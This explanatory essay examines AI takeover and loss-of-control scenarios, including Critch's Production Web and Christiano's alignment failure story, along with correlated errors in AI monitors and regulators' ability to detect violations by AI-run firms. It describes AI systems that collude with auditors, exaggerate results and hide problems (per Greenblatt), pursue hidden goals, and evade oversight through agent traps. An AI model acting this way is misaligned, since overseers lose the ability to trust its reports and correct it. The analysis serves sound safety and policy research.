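An advantage of 1% a year might escape notice, but governments would have centuries to react. An advantage of 50% would be obvious within a few years. Critch's argument is strongest for advantages between these two, or in an economy that AI has accelerated so much that decades of change happen in a few years. Politicians can also ignore a change they have noticed, especially if it is making their country richer.

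Critch replied to Christiano that other businesses would copy the successful group or invest in it, because this would often be their easiest way to gain influence. Copying would spread the new culture faster than the group's growth alone. But businesses would have this reason to copy or invest only if the group were already better at gaining influence, which Christiano had asked Critch to explain.

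Critch also drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with shared values can cooperate more easily than groups with mixed values. The power-seeking parts of different companies might then cooperate with one another better than the human institutions around them do. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with a story about companies competing for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals for free would do worse than one that sold them.

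Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. Such deals are possible because when one monopoly buys parts from another, each adds its own mark-up, and the final price can be so high that both lose sales. But companies run by people also make deals like this, without needing shared values. So Critch did not give Christiano an example of cooperation that power-seeking businesses could manage and others could not.

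Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. By this he meant that two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and its safety, until humanity dies out without having chosen to. He put the chance of a single group or system taking over the world at most at about 3%. He would have given much higher estimates for both three years earlier, but AI researchers had since become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments were putting pressure on the industry. He did not derive the 10% from a model, so it is mostly based on how plausible he found his own scenarios. He asked Shulman for an estimate in return, but Shulman did not give one.

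### Is it just misalignment?

Christiano considers the Production Web a case of ordinary misalignment. Shareholders own the companies, yet they end up with nothing and die with everyone else. He asked which decision would lead to that result if the AI systems were aligned with the shareholders, and he did not accept the story about the board as an answer. In his view, a system that keeps its owners satisfied at each decision while moving steadily further from what they want is a central example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent.

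Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree. A system can be aligned well enough for its owner to keep using it and still get many decisions slightly wrong. How much error the owner will tolerate depends on competition. He expects companies to wait until their systems are reliable enough to give them an advantage, but that standard may be much lower than the one needed to keep the whole economy safe for people.

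One commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work the board's corrections take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the main problem is the competition that makes the board skip that work. If the corrections take a large fraction of the effort that training took, Christiano's description fits better.

Critch conceded that he should have made it clearer that his stories were about failed bargaining. He accepted the word "misaligned" for companies with opaque goals, though he would have called them imperfectly aligned, and he agreed that better alignment would help. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. He also expected many users to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that please the board and pass the best audits people can understand, so commercial incentives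 might not make companies' AI systems safe enough.

Christiano's concession about audits means that companies like those in Critch's story could appear even if Christiano is right about the cause. A regulator that buys its AI assistants in the same market could also end up with systems that please officials and pass tests. Shulman's argument would then lose its premise that governments have honest advisers.

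The two men still disagree about which research would help most. Christiano thinks making each system do what its owner wants is the easiest way to reduce the danger. Critch would have more new researchers work on how companies and countries can reach agreements.

### States that no longer need their people

The Production Web is mostly about governments losing the ability to control AI-run firms. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments might lose the motive to do so. States have depended on people to do the work and pay the taxes, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has had a reason to keep it healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI systems do the work and the companies that own them pay the taxes, this reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence this way without any single breakthrough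 in AI and without openly hostile AI systems.

A hypothetical budget shows how the motive could change. Suppose a government collects 60 of every 100 dollars of revenue from wages and 40 from company profits. It is considering a rule for AI-run firms that would raise wages by 5% and lower profits by 5%. The rule would add 3 dollars of revenue from wages and lose 2 dollars from profits, a net gain of 1 dollar. If automation had already cut the revenue from wages to 12 dollars, with profits supplying the other 88, the same rule would add 0.60 dollars and lose 4.40, a net loss of 3.80 dollars.

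An aligned assistant would not remove this incentive, because if an official asked about the rule's effect on revenue, it would honestly report the loss. A government can neglect its people for decades without endangering its leaders, so Shulman's argument that leaders would act to save their own lives does not apply here.

Governments care about more than revenue. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. States that live on oil money are a closer comparison to a fully automated state. Many are undemocratic, and political scientists have long debated whether the oil is to blame. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But unlike a fully automated state, Norway still needs its people to work.

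*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a chain of events in which AI becomes more capable and spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford basic necessities. The paper treats this as an unintended result of many actors' decisions, so there is no single culprit to stop. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after the technology exists, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met. A government could meet those needs by taxing AI-run firms and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the political will that such payments depend on to weaken.

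A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), argues that this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption could easily be false. People without wages buy less, and companies that expect fewer sales may invest less in AI. Mass unemployment could also bring to power a government that restricts the technology while it still can. The Production Web offers a partial answer, since companies that supply one another can keep growing without human customers. But a recession or a hostile government could stop them before they reach that point.

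Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society, supported by new research. States would have to do much of this. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about incentives, states have the most reason to act now, while they still depend on people's work and taxes.

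## The case that automated oversight works until nobody can check it

In Critch's Production Web, regulators fail early because they cannot follow what automated companies do. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, regulators adopt AI and hold firms to account for a long time before failing.

### Regulation that succeeds

The story begins with AI systems running factories, warehouses and construction, and choosing investments using audits by other AI systems. People understand the boom at first, but later they can't judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results. The company pays its shareholders, customers like the product, and the investment account grows.

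This soon goes wrong. One AI adviser invests its client's money in a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Regulators eventually shut the scheme down, but people with bad advisers lose a lot. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any revenue.

People fix these problems by changing what they reward. Developers train AI systems by scoring their actions and reinforcing the ones that score well. After the Ponzi scheme, they stop scoring financial advisers only on the client's balance and heavily penalize any fraud discovered later. When someone corrects an audit, developers use the corrected figures and add a large penalty. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look wrong next year as well as today. Supervisors also audit the auditors and install so many sensors that a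 problem at one would show up on others.

The hardest test comes when drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort, because their attacks are difficult to trace to any person or company. New rules solve this with more cameras, detailed bookkeeping and an inventory of everyone who could build a dangerous drone. Automated regulators and police run the system and keep upgrading it. Someone is always held responsible for an attack, so AI systems everywhere learn not to cause one.

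These rules do little harm to the economy, because governments can forecast what each proposal would cost and choose those that keep the country competitive. This part of the story therefore has no race to loosen rules, which is what defeats regulators in one of Critch's versions. The automated regulators also move quickly through all five steps from violation to sanction. Governments are keeping pace on every measure that people have.

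### Warnings that nobody can judge

People don't understand how the drone rules work and know only that their city is safe. They judge treaties between countries the same way, by the fact that nobody is dying. Chief executives can still talk about their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points.

For a while, AI watchdogs explain dangers in terms that people can follow, and governments act on the warnings. Then the explanations become too complicated. A system trained to look for frightening stories can always find one, and people can no longer tell which are true. An ordinary AI auditor reports no problem, while a more sceptical one always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way officials understand. Officials can visit a factory and take it apart without learning what the parts are for, so they have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes consumer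 goods or weapons.

By this stage, the whole system works to ensure that nobody reports any trouble. That goal was reasonable while people understood the economy well enough that any serious trouble would be reported. The AI systems keep pursuing it after people lose that understanding. They prevent every disaster that would be visible, because their forecasts would include it. Eventually the systems for detecting problems fail without any sign of it in the reports, and people die or lose all their power.

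Until late in the story, people can still close the new factories while experts work out what is happening. No country does, because a country that stopped alone would fall behind militarily. One reader asked why AI negotiators could not help governments agree to stop together. Christiano replied that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the story's ending.

### Improving only what people can assess

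The argument behind the story applies to any regulator that relies on AI. To improve its monitoring, the regulator has to score different systems and keep the better ones. The score can count only violations that officials recognise or that instruments they already trust can detect. A higher score means that a system detects those violations better, but doesn't show whether it detects others. A government can therefore improve only the measures it can assess itself. Christiano writes that better sensors would still have to optimise "some metric we can already measure".

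This could mislead a government. Suppose, using invented figures, that penalties prevent 90% of the harmful acts that officials can recognise and none of the others. As the economy grows and becomes more complicated, firms have more opportunities to do harm, and officials can recognise a smaller share of that harm.

| Stage | Harmful acts a year without enforcement | Share officials can recognise | Remaining acts that officials see | Remaining acts that they miss |
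|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| Middle | 200 | 40% | 8 | 120 |
| Late | 800 | 10% | 8 | 720 |

Officials see eight harmful acts a year at every stage, while the actual annual total rises from 28 to 728. By the late stage, stricter enforcement would hardly help. Preventing 95% of recognisable acts instead of 90% would reduce the total by only 4, while teaching officials to recognise 20% of harmful acts instead of 10% would reduce it by 72.

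Christiano thinks people can learn to recognise more harmful acts only by having good new ideas about what to look for and by telling real warnings from false ones. In his story, they do this far too slowly. If officials learned as fast as the economy changed, they would still recognise 80% of harmful acts at the late stage, and their reports would remain a good guide.

People also trust many instruments they don't understand. A patient can rely on a blood test without knowing any chemistry, because someone has compared its results with known cases. A regulator can test an AI inspector in the same way if the truth comes out later, as it does when a fund collapses or a river is found to be poisoned. The truth would come out about many of the violations AI-run firms might commit, because unpaid workers and cheated customers notice and complain. Christiano's argument is much stronger for harms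 that nobody notices until it is too late to respond.

### How likely and how fast

Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that the story might be at the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

He doubted that society would be so competent and united. He thought a likely set of scenarios was one in which AI systems commit fraud and steal from people much earlier, and the mechanisms for correcting this break down as civilisation collapses. In those scenarios, regulators would fail to stop crimes that everyone could see.

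The story also assumes that AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people. They could instead learn some other goal and behave well only until they had enough power to pursue it. Christiano expected this to cause failure somewhat earlier and to make better sensors much less useful as a remedy. The story leaves out alignment research, though he expected a huge amount of it, much of it done by AI assistants.

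The speed of change matters a great deal. Christiano considered versions of his story in which the world takes three months, three years or 30 years to go from slightly strange to changing beyond recognition. He guessed it would take somewhere between three and 30 years. The story fits the three-year version best, though that pace felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster change would be much scarier and a much slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. If officials needed two years to understand a new kind of violation and build a reliable check for it, they could do this 15 times in 30 years, once in three years, and not at all in three months.

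### When AI systems make the same mistakes

Regulators could try to avoid this outcome by having several AI systems check one another, as Barak proposes. This can work only if the systems make different mistakes. If the regulator's AI and the firm's AI come from the same developer, or from developers that use similar training methods, both may misread a rule in the same way, and the regulator would then approve unlawful conduct.

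*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Models that graded less accurate models scored them too high, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

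Similarity to the judge can even make a worse system look better. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a model from the Qwen family judge a smaller Qwen model and a model from the Llama family. The judge rated the Qwen model correct 71% of the time and the Llama model 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

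Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each model correctly chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always fail on the same cases. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

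Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For the three models this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The number measures how much independent evidence their votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The correlation weakens Barak's case for adding monitors. Two independent monitors that each miss 30% of violations would both miss 9%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss

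0.3² + 0.56 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 21%.

The second monitor still helps, but much less. However, choosing between chatbot responses is a different task from detecting violations, so the correlation could be higher or lower for a regulator.

In this test, using models from several companies did little to diversify errors, though it might make a regulator less dependent on any one supplier. Errors by advanced models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models. Adding weaker models diversified errors more. Six advanced models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of the larger group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

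The same problem appears with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

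Leaders who consult several AI advisers may have the same difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models, including the older GPT-4o, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Researchers have only partly explained why models fail together. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a common fine-tuning method was responsible, but their judges' errors were slightly less correlated afterwards. Shared evidence can be a cause. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used a panel of three models to settle bets on real events. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been about 9 percentage points more accurate than a single model, but the gain was about 1 point. The models typically failed together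 because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. An AI inspector that relies on a firm's own records could have this problem however its developer trained it.

Human inspectors share errors too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research by Knight and Leveson, who found that teams of people working independently made correlated mistakes. The paper predicts that a person and an AI system will have less in common than two AI systems, but recommends measuring this, because a badly organised review can easily destroy a reviewer's independence. For example, an inspector who reads only an AI system's summary is unlikely to notice what the summary left out.

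Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A regulator could do this for the violations it understands. But if no person can recognise a violation, nobody can label examples of it, and agreement among AI judges could mean either that they are right or that they share a mistake. The measurements share this limit with Christiano's sensors.

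### A model of the oversight race

In 2026 the AI research group EleutherAI published David Johnston's mathematical model of whether oversight can keep up as AI improves. The model concerns the AI labour that builds new AI, so it applies to AI-run firms only by analogy.

Johnston divides this labour into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct later AI systems, and uncooperative work, which makes those systems harder to oversee. Each tends to produce more of its own kind, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident. People and cooperative AI find and fix misbehaviour, but they have more to check as the amount of AI labour grows. Johnston estimates that developers currently observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of AI work and that this is about half of all misbehaviour, so the true share is about 5%.

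With his central estimates, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. He treats anything above 10% as high risk, though he says that the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would bring the share under it:

- Cooperative AI produces uncooperative work by accident about half as often.
- Uncooperative work reproduces itself about 30% less effectively than cooperative work.
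- Developers invest about three times as much in monitoring, or monitoring turns out to be that much easier.
- Developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

Fixing problems faster soon stops helping. Even extremely fast fixing lowers the share only to about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have observed. Stricter penalties likewise achieved very little in the late stage of the example above.

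Johnston also ran the model with many different assumptions, and the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Low observed misbehaviour was a good sign but did not guarantee a good outcome. Every run that ended well could be matched with one that ended badly, with observed misbehaviour in the two runs staying within two percentage points throughout. If firms behave similarly, a government could not conclude from a lack of reported violations that its oversight was working.

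The 25% figure is very uncertain. Several inputs have only weak evidence, and Johnston treats all current misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, which he says is not true today. If only a tenth of it spread, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for showing that oversight will fail.

### Would an aligned assistant explain what it sees?

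A defender of Shulman's position could reply that there are no aligned assistants in Christiano's story. Its AI systems look for actions that people will approve of afterwards, and Christiano considers them all misaligned. An aligned assistant would tell an official that a factory was making weapons, explain as much as the official could follow, and admit what it was unsure of. The official would need only a good reason to trust the assistant, not an understanding of the factory.

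Christiano accepts much of this. He told one reader that if AI systems could demonstrate a danger in a way people understood, people would train some of them to do so. His ending therefore depends on dangers that people can't recognise even when someone points them out. An honest assistant could still warn officials, but its warning would look like those of the story's sceptical auditor, which always reports problems it can't demonstrate. Officials would need other evidence that the assistant was honest.

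Governments could mix cases with known answers into an AI assistant's ordinary work. This would catch an assistant that was careless or that lied about familiar violations. But people can write such tests only for violations they understand, so good results are weaker evidence of how the assistant handles unfamiliar ones.

Officials could also test whether the assistant's explanations teach them anything. After hearing it explain one case, they would judge similar cases without its help. If the explanations were sound, these officials should judge the cases more accurately than colleagues who had not heard them. Explanations that were only persuasive would make the officials more confident but no more accurate.

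EleutherAI suggests another test, preserving old AI systems and re-examining them with newer tools. In Anthropic's published evaluations, newer audits already tend to find more misbehaviour in the same older models, so the earlier audits probably missed some. If re-examinations eventually stopped finding anything new in old systems, while audits of recent systems kept improving, researchers could estimate how much each earlier audit had missed. A regulator could preserve and re-examine firms' records in the same way. The results would arrive late, and Johnston does not consider the method conclusive.

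Evidence about current models is mixed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI systems often exaggerate their results and fail to mention problems, mostly on difficult tasks that are hard to check. AI reviewers assessed straightforward work reasonably well but often missed cheating, especially if he had not told them what kind to look for. He thinks the systems are learning to make their work look good faster than they are learning to do it well.

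Greenblatt relied mainly on his own experience giving unusually hard tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. He did not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, criticising the post's overall mood but not disputing its specific claims.

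Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce the problem within a year on tasks like his. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. His forecast suggests a way to test the reply to Christiano. Experts could sample work that nobody would normally check and review it for as long as they needed. If AI systems were as honest on that work as on work that people routinely check, regulators would have some reason to trust the systems with cases that regulators can't check. If the systems became more honest only where people were checking, Christiano's story would look more likely.

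## Whether regulators can see violations in time

Most of the violations an AI-run firm might commit are familiar, unlike the harms that Christiano's story depends on, which nobody can recognise. An official who looked at the right records would recognise a false invoice, a laundered payment or a manipulated price. The hard part is finding those records among millions of others before the harm grows. Financial regulators have long used software for this, so most of the evidence comes from them.

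### From data to decision

AI-assisted supervision starts with data. The law requires firms to report certain facts, and they usually do so after the event. Zhang (2025), in *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity*, describes supervisors who rely on quarterly or annual figures while financial firms update their products daily. A violation that starts halfway through a quarter goes unreported for at least 45 days, and an activity that doubles every 30 days almost triples in that time. Zhang proposes that regulators' software read firms' ledgers continuously. He cites Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which has given supervisors better data in real time.

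Even a continuous feed contains only what the regulator asked for. Zhang gives the example of an AI lender that bases its decisions on location data and other information that no official form mentions. Reed and colleagues describe a similar gap among the companies that build and use an AI system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, the company that adapts the model knows what it changed, and the firm using it knows the business, but none of them understands the whole system. A firm could therefore answer every question honestly and still omit an important fault.

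The regulator's software then searches the data for signs of a violation. Some programs learn from confirmed past cases. If money launderers have often gathered money from many accounts into one and quickly sent it on to many others, the program learns to flag accounts with that pattern. Other programs have no past cases to learn from, so they learn what ordinary activity looks like and flag whatever differs from it. An honest firm that does something new will also look unusual, and AI-run firms may do new things often.

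Software can also do much of the investigation that follows, such as checking whether figures in different filings agree, sorting documents and tracing who owns a company. An official then decides whether to act. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) points out that a regulator who refuses a firm a licence has to give clear reasons, which is difficult if a sophisticated model, even if it predicts accurately, combines so many variables that nobody can easily tell which ones produced the result. A regulator who freezes a firm's account would have the same problem.

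### How far regulators have got

The Cambridge survey covered 130 central banks and other financial regulators, along with several hundred financial firms and AI suppliers. Among the firms, 40% described their use of AI as advanced, compared with 20% of the regulators. Almost half of the regulators were only exploring AI or did not use it. The table shows how many regulators used AI for some of the tasks that matter most for detecting violations. For each task, it leaves out regulators that said the task did not apply to them.

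| Task | In full use | In pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
| Watching markets for misconduct | 9% | 22% |
| Supervising firms' controls on money laundering | 10% | 17% |
| Protecting consumers from misconduct | 7% | 18% |
| Inspections and other supervision | 5% | 19% |
| Collecting evidence | 6% | 10% |

Other surveys give different impressions because they count different things. The Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse* reports that 171 financial authorities in 107 countries have supervisory technology in operation, but much of it may not involve AI. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that the share of supervisors using AI rose from 24% to about 74% in a year. Only 35 institutions supplied data, and their most common use of AI was summarising, which saves time but won't necessarily help them find more fraud. S&P Global cites a survey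 in which 2% of supervisors had adopted generative AI widely, compared with 30% of financial institutions.

Regulators do not need as much AI as all the firms they supervise combined, because they can concentrate on the riskiest firms, but they first have to know which those are. According to Global News, only 24% of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Most of these authorities therefore could not identify the AI-run firms they supervise from their own data.

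### Tests on simulated money laundering

The best measurements come from experiments by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Money launderers often move funds through several banks so that no single bank sees the whole route. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* tested whether analysing payments across institutions and borders would reveal more of these routes. In the first phase, completed in 2023, this analysis detected up to three times as much laundering as the usual method, in which each institution applies fixed rules to its own data. It also reduced false alarms by up to 80%.

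Both figures are best cases from a test on artificial data. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the test covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, with money-laundering patterns embedded in the data. The second phase is meant to test such methods under real conditions, where privacy law and incompatible data could hinder them.

*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions over a year. Each detection method flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest. Banks working separately found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system's operator found 39% because, although it could see payments between banks, it knew less about the customers. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they found 12% more illicit accounts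 than before, or about 49% of the total.

Because about 1% of the accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1%, the share of flags that were correct was about the same as the share of illicit accounts found. So roughly 56% of the accounts the banks flagged belonged to innocent customers, and the figure was about 51% with the operator's help.

Hertha also tested three laundering patterns that were absent from the models' training data. The operator's findings helped more here, improving detection by 26%. But programs that only looked for unusual activity did far worse than programs trained on confirmed cases. That is a problem for regulators because AI-run firms may invent violations that nobody has confirmed.

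The simulation included no business accounts, so its results may not carry over to firms. Its launderers also followed patterns the researchers set in advance, but a rogue firm could change its methods once regulators started to catch it.

Agencies mostly publish figures on what they caught. In October 2024, for example, the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover 1 billion dollars of cheque fraud in a year. Such figures are good evidence that the software is useful, but working out how much it misses requires an estimate of the total. Hertha's report cites an estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds.

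### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detection program produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000,000 firms are rogue, and a program flags 99% of the rogue firms and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 99 rogue firms and 9,999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct.

If *r* is the share of firms that are rogue, *d* the share of rogue firms that the program detects, and *f* the share of honest firms it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

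*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

For half of the alarms to be correct, *f* has to be about as small as *r*, which here means wrongly flagging only about one honest firm in 10,000. Aurora's best result, an 80% cut in false alarms, would still leave about 20 honest firms on the list for every rogue one.

False alarms lengthen the enforcement lag because someone has to check them. If each alarm takes an investigator two days, 50 investigators working 220 days a year would need almost two years to check all the alarms. On average, a rogue firm would wait about 11 months to be investigated.

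A second check can make the list much shorter. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 98 rogue firms and 100 honest ones will fail both checks. Investigators would finish in eight working days. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, and even a little overlap would leave many more honest firms on the list. The table shows the results for different correlations between the two checks' errors.

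| Correlation between errors | Rogue firms flagged by both | Honest firms flagged by both | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.56 | 99 | 5,643 | 2% |
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The third row uses the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models, though on a different task. A regulator will probably gain more from giving a second model different evidence than from having it read the same files. If one model analyses a firm's payments, for instance, the other could compare the firm's declared output with its electricity use, or read customer complaints.

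Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more frequent. If a program checks every firm daily and wrongly flags a random 1% of honest firms each time, it will flag about 97% of honest firms at least once a year. In practice, the program would probably flag the same unusual firms repeatedly, which would spare most of the others but be very unfair to those few.

The share of alarms that are correct rises as violations become more common. With 10,000 rogue firms instead of 100, the same program would raise 9,900 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. Automated detection therefore works best once violations are widespread, which is late for a regulator trying to stop the first rogue firms.

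### Oversight in layers

Software could also deal with many false alarms before they reach a person. Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight for markets in which AI agents trade with one another:

1. AI overseers watch transactions as they happen, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider instability.
2. Automated systems take over the flagged cases. They can temporarily freeze an account or a transaction while they gather data.
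3. Human experts review only the cases that are most complex, unfamiliar or serious.

In the second layer, the freeze comes within seconds and the judgement follows. A court normally judges a firm before it imposes a sanction, which can take months. If a firm's agent started making fraudulent payments at two in the morning, it might lose access to its account at once, and an expert could examine the case later that morning.

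This speed is tolerable only if the freezes rarely hit honest firms or do them little harm. In the example above, a single check would freeze 9,999 honest firms. An hour's freeze might do most of them very little harm, but a week without access to money could ruin a small business. The regulator would have to limit how long the software can keep an account frozen before a person reviews the case, and the number of false alarms would determine how many reviewers it needs.

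Tomašev and colleagues want the system to be based on ledgers whose entries nobody can alter and audit trails in a standard format. Investigators need good records because an agent's misconduct can have many causes, each of which would need a different remedy. Tomašev and colleagues list seven causes, including a fault in the underlying model, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, and behaviour that emerges only when several agents interact.

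A ledger that nobody can alter can still contain false entries. Vendo recorded purchases it had never made, and such a ledger would have preserved those records. An overseer could catch this by checking whether the supplier had a matching entry, unless the supplier was colluding with the firm or did not use the ledger.

A rogue firm could also try to manipulate a regulator's AI, which has to read whatever the firm files. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", websites or other material designed to make an AI agent disobey its instructions. They mainly worry about fraudsters who trick people's shopping or banking agents into spending money, but a firm could put similar material in its filings.

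Nobody has yet run such a system at scale. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy supply or a city's delivery vehicles. The agents' owners would be cooperating, so these pilots would give less evidence of how well the technology works on firms that want to hide their activity.

### Five years from crash to charge

Automated trading provides the longest record of how regulators cope with machines that act faster than they do. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says nearly 1 trillion dollars of value temporarily disappeared. Some shares fell to 1 dollar while others rose above 100,000 dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American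 share trading, took months to work out what had happened, largely because it lacked the tools and data.

The responses to this "flash crash" took very different amounts of time.

| Response | When it came |
|---|---|
| An exchange's software paused trading in a key futures contract | During the crash, for five seconds |
| The SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares | After five weeks |
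| Regulators published their account of the causes | After almost five months |
| American authorities announced charges against a trader | After almost five years |
| Brokers began reporting to a new national database of trades | After ten years |

The regulators' account put much of the blame on a single large sell order that a mutual fund company had executed by computer. In April 2015, they charged someone else, Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders about demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash, but the authorities alleged that he kept manipulating prices until shortly before his arrest. Regulators took almost five years to charge him, even though the crash had drawn their attention to the market and the day in question.

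### The state of the audit trail

The SEC responded to the lack of data by ordering exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders and trades in American shares and options. It approved the plan in 2016. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* describes the database as the only comprehensive source of its kind and crucial to investigations of insider trading and market manipulation. The SEC has used it, for example, in a case about an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other investors' orders.

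The audit trail speeds up investigations, but it was not built to stop a crash in progress. According to a National Law Review summary of proposed savings, its operator calls it a historical record, not a real-time system, and therefore considered it safe to stop reprocessing late-arriving data. A regulator who had to intervene within minutes would need a different system.

It has also cost far more than planned. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, by the American law firm Katten, puts the annual cost at over $248 million, compared with an estimate of $55.8 million. An SEC (2026) fact sheet attributes part of the increase to much heavier trading than expected. Regulators of AI-run firms could face similar overruns, since AI agents can trade far more often than people and each transaction adds to the data.

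Conservative critics also objected on privacy grounds to a government-mandated database of investors' personal details, and the SEC has since stopped collecting those details. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern now has to get the investor's name elsewhere, for instance from the broker, which takes longer.

In April 2026 the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) opened a review of the whole audit trail system, including whether to abolish it. Better Markets urged the SEC not to dismantle it any further. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to keep the audit trail but take direct control of it. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC found the system hard to administer because it has 29 owners, namely the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body. Under the proposal, Congress would pay the SEC's costs of running it. Firms would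 report much the same data as today, and they must keep reporting while the SEC considers comments.

Direct control could make the system easier to improve, but it would also let a future Congress weaken the system by cutting its budget, without changing any rule on what firms must report. Sixteen years after the crash, the technology works, but it is still unsettled who should own and pay for it.

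### Controls that need no decision

The fastest response to the 2010 flash crash came from a rule that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already programmed. At the worst moment, its software paused trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because they had no such mechanism.

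A rule like this is called a circuit breaker. The United States now halts all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and no official had to judge whether the panic was justified.

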